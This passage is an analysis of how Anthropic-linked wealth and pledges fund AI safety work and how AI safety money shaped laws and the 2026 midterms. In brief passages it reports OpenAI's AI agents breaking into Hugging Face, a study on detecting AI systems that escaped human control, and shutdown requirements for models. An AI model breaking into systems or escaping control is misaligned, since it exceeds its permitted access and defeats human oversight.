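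Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 FTX's administrators asked a court to let them demand records from the Center for AI Safety.

The Anthropic shares were one of FTX's best assets. Augment puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company. The administrators sold most of it in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest a few months later. The total, about $1.3 billion, went towards repaying creditors. If later share issues had halved the stake to 4%, it would have been worth $60 billion at Anthropic's offering price, about 45 times what the administrators got. They could hardly have made FTX's customers wait, since nobody knew Anthropic would do so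 well.

### What Anthropic's founders, staff and board have promised

Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the offering price this comes to:

1.69 billion × 0.8 × $83 = about $112 billion

Dario Amodei explained the pledge in January 2026 by warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom, and nobody could sue them for changing their minds. They would lose little power by giving, because a founder who keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing still helps decide how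 to vote the founders' controlling share.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. The match therefore averages 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The company pays its part in non-voting shares, and the other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* says that Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense for this giving in figures it showed to prospective investors.

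*Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) repeats a former Anthropic employee's account of a job interview in which the interviewer asked whether he would commit two thirds of his shares to charity. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. If other candidates had similar interviews, some of the pledges may reflect what Anthropic looked for in recruits as much as what the donors would have chosen on their own.

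Anthropic set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 with 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the board could first add to the Fund at $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion.

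The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year or publish a tax return. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary" (*From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to report on the Fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations. It chose this structure so that it could switch between giving to charities and directly paying groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

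| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw it | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $20 billion | A gift is final once the shares reach a charity | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts and the terms of the scheme | As employees give |
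| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the Fund | No timetable |

Together these holdings make up nearly 18% of Anthropic, a little less than the company's figure of "roughly a fifth". Almost none of this money can be spent yet. Under the terms of the listing, most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365, although both periods could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results. Many employees will probably give their shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction. The donor can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for the account to pass it on.

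Anthropic has already promised some cash, though none of it is meant to prevent extinction. It has pledged $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a scheme that places young workers in nonprofits to help those organizations use AI.

### A price that moved 44% in days

The pledges consist of shares, so their value changes every trading day. The week after the listing the price fell to $73.85, and on 30 November it closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Multiplying the number of shares by each price gives:

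| Share price | Founders' pledge | Employees' shares and match | Public Benefit Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85, the low | $100 billion | $59 billion | $63 billion | About $220 billion |
| $83, the offering price | $112 billion | $66 billion | $70 billion | About $250 billion |
| $106.45, on 30 November | $144 billion | $85 billion | $90 billion | About $320 billion |

The roughly $100 billion gap between the low and the 30 November price is about 100 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. No charity gained or lost any money in that week, but several are planning for the expected gifts. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has found investors to help it supply many more of the $15 phones that recipients need. Coefficient Giving has urged safety groups to grow before other donors' money arrives. The phones will be useful whatever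 happens to Anthropic's shares, but a research group that doubles its staff would have to lay people off if the gifts didn't come, much as some Future Fund grantees had to abandon their plans.

The comparison with FTX is unfair to Anthropic in other ways. FTX gave away money it owed to its customers, whereas Anthropic's donors own their shares. If Anthropic's share price collapsed, charities would receive less in future, but they could normally keep the money from shares they had already sold. In both cases, though, a great many gifts depend on one company.

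### Where $37 billion a year would come from

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the giving that donors intend. The Associated Press calls this "napkin math". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects a similar amount, about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so either amount would raise that total by about 6%.

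Such a forecast needs an assumption about how much the shares are worth, how much of the promised money donors really give and how fast they spend it. The calculation here is a rough check on these assumptions and doesn't reproduce Ransohoff's or Berger's method. At the offering price, Anthropic's promises come to about $248 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion stake gives $415 billion, and:

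giving per year = $415 billion × share paid out each year

| Share paid out each year | All promises kept | Founders give nothing | All promises kept, but shares lose half their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| 9% | $37 billion | $27 billion | $19 billion |
| 15% | $62 billion | $45 billion | $31 billion |

Donors would have to spend about 9% a year to reach $37 billion from these sources alone. That is nearly twice the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. The OpenAI Foundation's goal for the coming year is 0.6%. Other AI fortunes would add to the total. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks the sense of danger around AI may make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones, although he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy points out that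 spending a fortune well is hard even for someone who wants to.

Only part of the money would go to AI safety. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes a great deal will go to people in extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects more funding for animals. The US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will soon donate to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children. Anthropic may prefer to avoid the movement's stranger-sounding causes. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that a former White House official mocked the company by circulating a 2010 post in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death".

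But even a tenth of $37 billion would be $3.7 billion a year, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

### Moskovitz's shares

Dustin Moskovitz has tried to avoid profiting from Anthropic, which he helped to start. He gave money to OpenAI early on but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He then invested in Anthropic and became a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit. Their spokesman told the New York Times that they did this so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling the shares, but wouldn't name the nonprofit, according to the extract that Jacobine posted.

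On the day of the listing, Moskovitz publicly urged Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which most of Anthropic's new shareholders didn't want. A slowdown might reduce the value of the nonprofit's shares, but it might also increase it, because Anthropic was ahead and a slowdown agreed by everyone could keep it there.

After the transfer, a higher share price no longer makes the couple richer, but it still gives the nonprofit more to spend. The couple hasn't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether Good Ventures holds the shares, whether they will fund Coefficient Giving's grants, or how much of the largest AI safety budget depends on Anthropic. A private foundation has to list its investments in a public tax return, but the return may not appear until more than a year after the foundation receives them. Other kinds of nonprofit can disclose less about particular holdings.

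### Which decisions could the money bend?

A safety group has a conflict of interest if doing its job well would reduce its income. This can happen even if no AI company pays the group. If its donors hold shares in an AI company, the group has a reason to want those shares to do well, even though its work may be to show that the company's models are dangerous.

The size of this incentive varies greatly between decisions. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $40 million a year and gets 90% of it from one funder. Half of that funder's wealth is in shares of a single AI company, and its grants rise and fall with its wealth.

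| Event | Loss to the evaluator each year |
|---|---|
| Its critical report lowers the company's share price by 1% | $180,000 |
| A ban on further AI development lowers the price by 80% | $14.4 million |
| The funder dislikes its work and stops paying | $36 million |

So an evaluator has little reason to soften one report for fear of how the stock market will react. It has a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with its main funder, who may own shares, know the company's leaders or believe in its strategy. Personal ties are close in AI safety. Karnofsky, for example, has worked for both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

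The pressure on an evaluator would mostly affect judgments that outsiders can't check. The evaluator decides which dangers to test for, whether to accept a company's redactions, and whether to call a result worrying or merely unexpected. It might publish after a listing instead of before. A group that advises governments might favour a law requiring audits over one that stops large training runs, because audits would do less damage to AI companies' value and might bring the group more work. It could do so sincerely, since people easily persuade themselves that what suits them is right. Stock makes the same complaint about rich effective altruists in general.

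A foundation that owns shares in AI companies has to decide whether to fund campaigns to halt AI and when to sell its shares. It may want to keep them for the reason Jaan Tallinn gave for investing, that the shares should rise just when AI safety needs more money. But the longer it keeps them, the more its future grants depend on the companies it may need to oppose.

Employees may feel the strongest pressure. Someone who has pledged shares that she can't give away until next spring might stay quiet until then, for the charities' sake as well as her own. If Anthropic matches her gift three to one, and an argument prevents her from donating $1 million in shares, the charities would also lose the $3 million match.

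### Redwood and METR

Redwood Research shows how hard it can be to tell which way funding influences an organization. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, including Redwood, to investigate. Stan reports that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which has recently given it over $70 million across two years. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, gave their shares to a nonprofit that has a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

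If this chain of money influenced Redwood, it could make Redwood too hard on OpenAI, since a damaging report might help Anthropic, or too gentle, since a serious accident could frighten investors away from all AI companies. Nothing suggests that Redwood was either. The effect through share prices would be tiny, and it would be strange for Redwood to shade its findings to help an investment that its funder had given away. Redwood depends much more directly on Coefficient Giving's approval.

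Stan writes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Stan's description is exaggerated for Redwood's current income, which comes from a funder whose fortune began with Facebook. But it might describe the next few years well if gifts from AI employees become the largest source of safety funding. The Facebook fortune isn't neutral either, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, is building frontier AI.

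METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, has had a wider range of donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings together donors from many fields, committed about $17 million to it. METR's early history also shows the risk of depending on a donor's fortune, because the $1.25 million that FTX gave its parent organisation came from one that disappeared within months.

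METR's report on Anthropic, published two weeks before the listing, is evidence that an evaluator in this position can publish something inconvenient. Some investors may have welcomed the finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but it's hard to see how the company benefited when METR revealed how much evidence it had removed.

### Do people who depend on this money stay quiet?

Many people in AI safety criticised Anthropic around the time of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI by itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September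 over safety, spoke at the protest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had also questioned Anthropic's weaker security rules in 2025, when Redwood's largest funder had close ties to the company.

These cases show that the money doesn't silence everyone, but they don't show how many people kept quiet, since unpublished criticism leaves no public record. Coxon had already left the company, and Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, so neither is typical of people hoping for a grant. A better test would compare how often and how harshly groups with and without money from AI shareholders criticise the companies. Even then, a difference wouldn't prove that the money had changed anyone's mind, because people who distrust Anthropic may refuse its employees' money.

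A defender can also point out that if half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees give, a safety group could have more than 2,000 possible supporters, none of whom could ruin it alone. Shorb says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he sees a large role for medium-sized donors. Having many donors would have protected grantees from losing one patron's favour, but it wouldn't protect them from a fall in the share price, because all these donors hold the same shares. Many of them also work together and may share opinions about which critics are reasonable.

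### Paying for independent scrutiny

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that sustained funding from outside the industry would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change. They want an international monitoring body independent of AI companies, and think philanthropists could fund it now. It is unclear whether a gift from an Anthropic engineer counts as money from outside the industry. The engineer is a private person and the company has no say over the gift, but its size depends on the company's success.

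Selling the shares quickly would remove much of that dependence. A charity that sold $1 billion of Anthropic shares and bought government bonds would no longer lose money if Anthropic's value fell. It would also give up any further gains, as FTX's administrators did when they sold their Anthropic shares in 2024. The charity would still depend on its donor if the donor decided each year whether to renew the grant.

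An endowment would deal with that as well. If donors gave an evaluator $1 billion outright, it could spend 4%, or $40 million, a year whatever it published. The donors would lose the power to stop paying if the evaluator became careless or irrelevant, which is presumably why few funders do this. A grant for five or ten years would be a compromise. Resolution and Epoch AI already have multi-year grants but will need to impress a funder again when these run out.

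Governments could fund evaluators instead, for example with the tax on AI chips that the economist Charles Jones suggested. No donor would control that money, but the tax would also raise less if the AI boom ended. Politicians could also withdraw the funding, and they may have their own reasons to dislike an evaluator's report.

The easiest step is for evaluators to disclose, next to each assessment, how much of their income comes from people or institutions with AI shares, and which companies those shares are in. Readers could then judge whether a funder's stake in Anthropic had influenced a report on OpenAI. Redwood couldn't disclose this fully today unless Moskovitz and Tuna told it which nonprofit holds their shares.

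## Campaign money and the fight over AI laws

Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government can make every developer withhold it. Effective altruist donors have paid for much of the research and advice behind proposed AI laws, and Anthropic has funded groups that campaign for them. OpenAI's president and some of AI's biggest investors have paid for campaigns to keep regulation light. The two sides fought over a California bill in 2024 and over seats in Congress in 2026.

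### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and later versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Nobody would have needed a licence, but the developer of such a model had to:

- write a safety plan and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy it controlled;
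- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or damage on a similar scale.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Only the first had close ties to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.5 million from FTX. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by opposing the courts' use of biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action belonged to a network that campaigned for guaranteed incomes.

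The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. Opponents noticed that a law requiring audits might bring the company customers, and he gave up his shares that summer.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Anthropic first asked for changes, wanting the state to punish companies for catastrophes rather than enforce precautions beforehand. In August, Wiener followed industry advice and dropped a proposed new regulator and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante's coverage for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival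 AI company, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and so could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for something trivial.

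The first objection is a reason for adding dangerous small models to the bill, not for exempting the largest ones. The second works better for harms that depend on where people use AI, such as unfair hiring, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous however most customers use it. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, had warned that the bill would stifle innovation and put that position at risk. The sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

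### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state, and they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety work. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote. As passed, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, said in a headline that she had gutted it.

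| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
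| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main duties in both new laws apply to developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year. The laws require a company to tell the public what precautions it has chosen, so its rivals and critics can hold it to them, but they don't set a minimum standard for those precautions. The fines are also tiny for such companies. Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every eight minutes from July to September 2026.

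### Fellowships and think tanks

Effective altruist donors have spent years helping people who understand AI get jobs in government. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where Helen Toner worked while she was on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy later became a large funder of AI research at RAND. It also paid for much of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology specialists, places them in congressional offices and federal agencies, and pays their salaries.

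In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working for agencies and congressional committees that were shaping AI policy. Critics called this covert lobbying. Unlike lobbyists, who must register and disclose who is paying them, fellows work inside government offices and may help write bills.

RAND offers stronger evidence of overlapping interests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the Georgetown centre's first director. For part of 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would later choose most of the company's board. The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, but Matheny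 was helping to oversee a frontier developer while running an organisation that advised the government on how to regulate such developers.

Horizon replied that it doesn't tell its fellows what to think, and that they answer to the officials they work for. The practice is also much older than effective altruism, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s. In 2023, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google paid for some of its AI fellows. These donors mostly disclosed their grants, so "covert" is too strong. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if it can choose people who already agree with it. A congressional office with no expert of its own may get most of its advice on AI from one school of thought without realising it.

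The same donors support journalism. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), the Washington Examiner made this charge about groups that warn the public about AI, including the Tarbell Center, which places fellows in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These ties are a reason to check Transformer's judgments about the safety movement against other sources, though they don't make its reporting wrong.

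### Do safety laws protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to control an industry end up serving the companies in it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The argument is that large companies can easily afford lawyers and audits that small competitors can't. Sam Altman had proposed licences for powerful models in his 2023 Senate testimony, and requiring a licence can keep newcomers out.

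Suppose that obeying a law like SB 1047 costs $5 million a year. That would add 0.5% to the bill of a developer that spends $1 billion on training, and 5% to the bill of one that spends $100 million. A startup that spends $50 million would pay nothing, because the law wouldn't cover it. So the burden would fall hardest on a company just large enough to challenge the leaders, while most startups would escape it.

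OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill favored the leading companies. Anthropic's endorsement fits that theory better, but the company also asked for weaker enforcement, which would have helped its competitors as much as itself. The safety movement's interest in regulation also predates Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky discussed regulation in 2016, five years before the company was founded, and thought that regulating so early would probably do harm.

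The charge is weak against SB 53, which places only a small burden on any developer. It is stronger against licences or limits on the pace of AI development, which could keep the current leaders ahead, and many people who favour such rules have friends at Anthropic, work there or own shares in it. It hardly applies to a ban on building more powerful AI, because the leading companies would lose the most.

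### The White House turns on effective altruism

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Within days senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration also ran a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI doom. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that his critics prepared a hostile briefing on him before the dinner.

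The attacks had some basis, since Anthropic and effective altruism do have close ties. But they also suited the administration. Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called them a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. Much of that worry was about jobs, children and electricity bills, and it didn't come from effective altruism.

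### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Much of the money in the midterm elections went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

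A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, puts Anthropic's gifts to its nonprofit arm at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings, found that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because when they pay for lobbying or research, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

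Some individual donors came from the effective altruism movement. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in its New York community, told Curi that he gave because he feared Leading the Future would scare candidates into silence. Employees of OpenAI and Redwood Research also gave.

By Gage's count, super PACs that favour AI safety rules had outspent those on the industry's side by 6 November, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The cryptocurrency industry spent about twice that total, $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

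The figures for Leading the Future may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### What the money bought

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
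| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat; Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| California's 11th district | Public First backed Scott Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won |
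| Texas's 35th district | Public First backed Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican | De La Cruz lost |

The sums come from Stan and most of the results from Gage, who notes that election filings show only $3.2 million for Graham. Sledge also gives a slightly lower total for the New York primary, $21.3 million for both networks, which is still more than two fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

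Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Leading the Future could claim to have punished an author of the RAISE Act, but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the industry didn't gain an ally. Leading the Future's network then spent cautiously, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly on candidates who were sure to win. Gage counts three competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, in South Carolina.

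Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted candidates they considered too friendly to the AI industry. Gage reports that all 11 targets lost, but one senator is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten people. Most were Republicans, who might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

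The Public First network chose candidates from both parties for their views on AI, but their party mattered a lot to whether they won. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost.

### Did AI decide votes?

Two polls gave very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters, but both can be right because they asked different questions. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that asked people to pick the single most important issue, and fewer than 0.5% named either one. Neither poll shows how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI.

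The parties behaved as if it mattered. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' campaign committee had suggested messages about AI or data centres to its allies in almost half of the key House races. One Montana advertisement showed Paul Christiano, by then a director of the OpenAI Foundation, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

After the election, Hashim concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. A site with links to the safety movement had a strong incentive to claim more, which makes this judgment more credible. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the issue greater weight, agreeing that many factors drove the result but saying AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue" and expecting it to top the new Congress's agenda. The law firm advises companies facing congressional inquiries, so it has a reason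 to stress the attention they will get. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres.

The clearest evidence comes from the ballot measures, where people voted on the subject itself. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local votes in ten states. Those votes were about buildings and power supplies, though, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on AI extinction risk.

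Politicians can still read the result as permission to act. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed safeguards. Hashim expects a tougher bill to pass early in 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. It would need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

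### The lawsuit over slowing down

Until such a law passes, companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's appeal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. They sued under the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition unreasonably. If companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would get less for their money.

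The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Competitors may say similar things, or even act alike, without having made one. It will also be hard to show that anyone slowed down, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But the case matters for what companies do next, because the law treats three kinds of restraint very differently:

- A company can slow down alone, which is legal but achieves little if its rivals carry on.
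- Companies can jointly ask the government for a law, since the courts protect such requests even when the law would reduce competition.
- If companies agree among themselves to slow down, a good motive may not save them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that it protected public safety.

OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on capability belongs to the last group unless a government requires or approves it. Agreements on safety tests alone would be easier to defend, because companies could still compete to build better models. Altman said safety work needn't wait for the government waiver that Amodei wanted. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

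A voluntary promise can cause trouble even when a company makes it alone. WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making one, and to check that it matches what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, but it also gives companies another reason to promise as little as possible.

### Where the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further than the laws in California and New York. From the loosest to the strictest, the main proposals are:

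| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's national rulebook | Regulate lightly and override state laws | Industry campaign |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Make developers publish safety plans and report incidents | State law |
| SB 1047 | Also require audits and the ability to shut models down | Vetoed |
| Testing and approval | Let the government stop the release of a dangerous model | Hashim's forecast for 2027 |
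| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Stop developers using AI to build better AI | Casar's priority for the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced, not passed |
| MIRI's treaty | Cap the computing power used in training worldwide, with inspections | Proposal |

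The Act would ban superintelligence outright, whereas an approval system lets a company go ahead once it has shown that a model is safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also called for a ban, but set conditions for lifting it.

The list of precursor traits is the hardest part to get right. A narrow list would let a company approach superintelligence by a route it doesn't mention, while a broad one would cover useful products. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. An American ban also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, which is why MIRI wants a treaty.

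Casar's narrower ban looks more likely to pass, but it would be difficult to enforce. AI already writes software and runs experiments for its developers, so an inspector would have to decide when ordinary help with programming becomes AI improving itself. The ban would be especially damaging to Anthropic if Zvi Mowshowitz is right that the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI.
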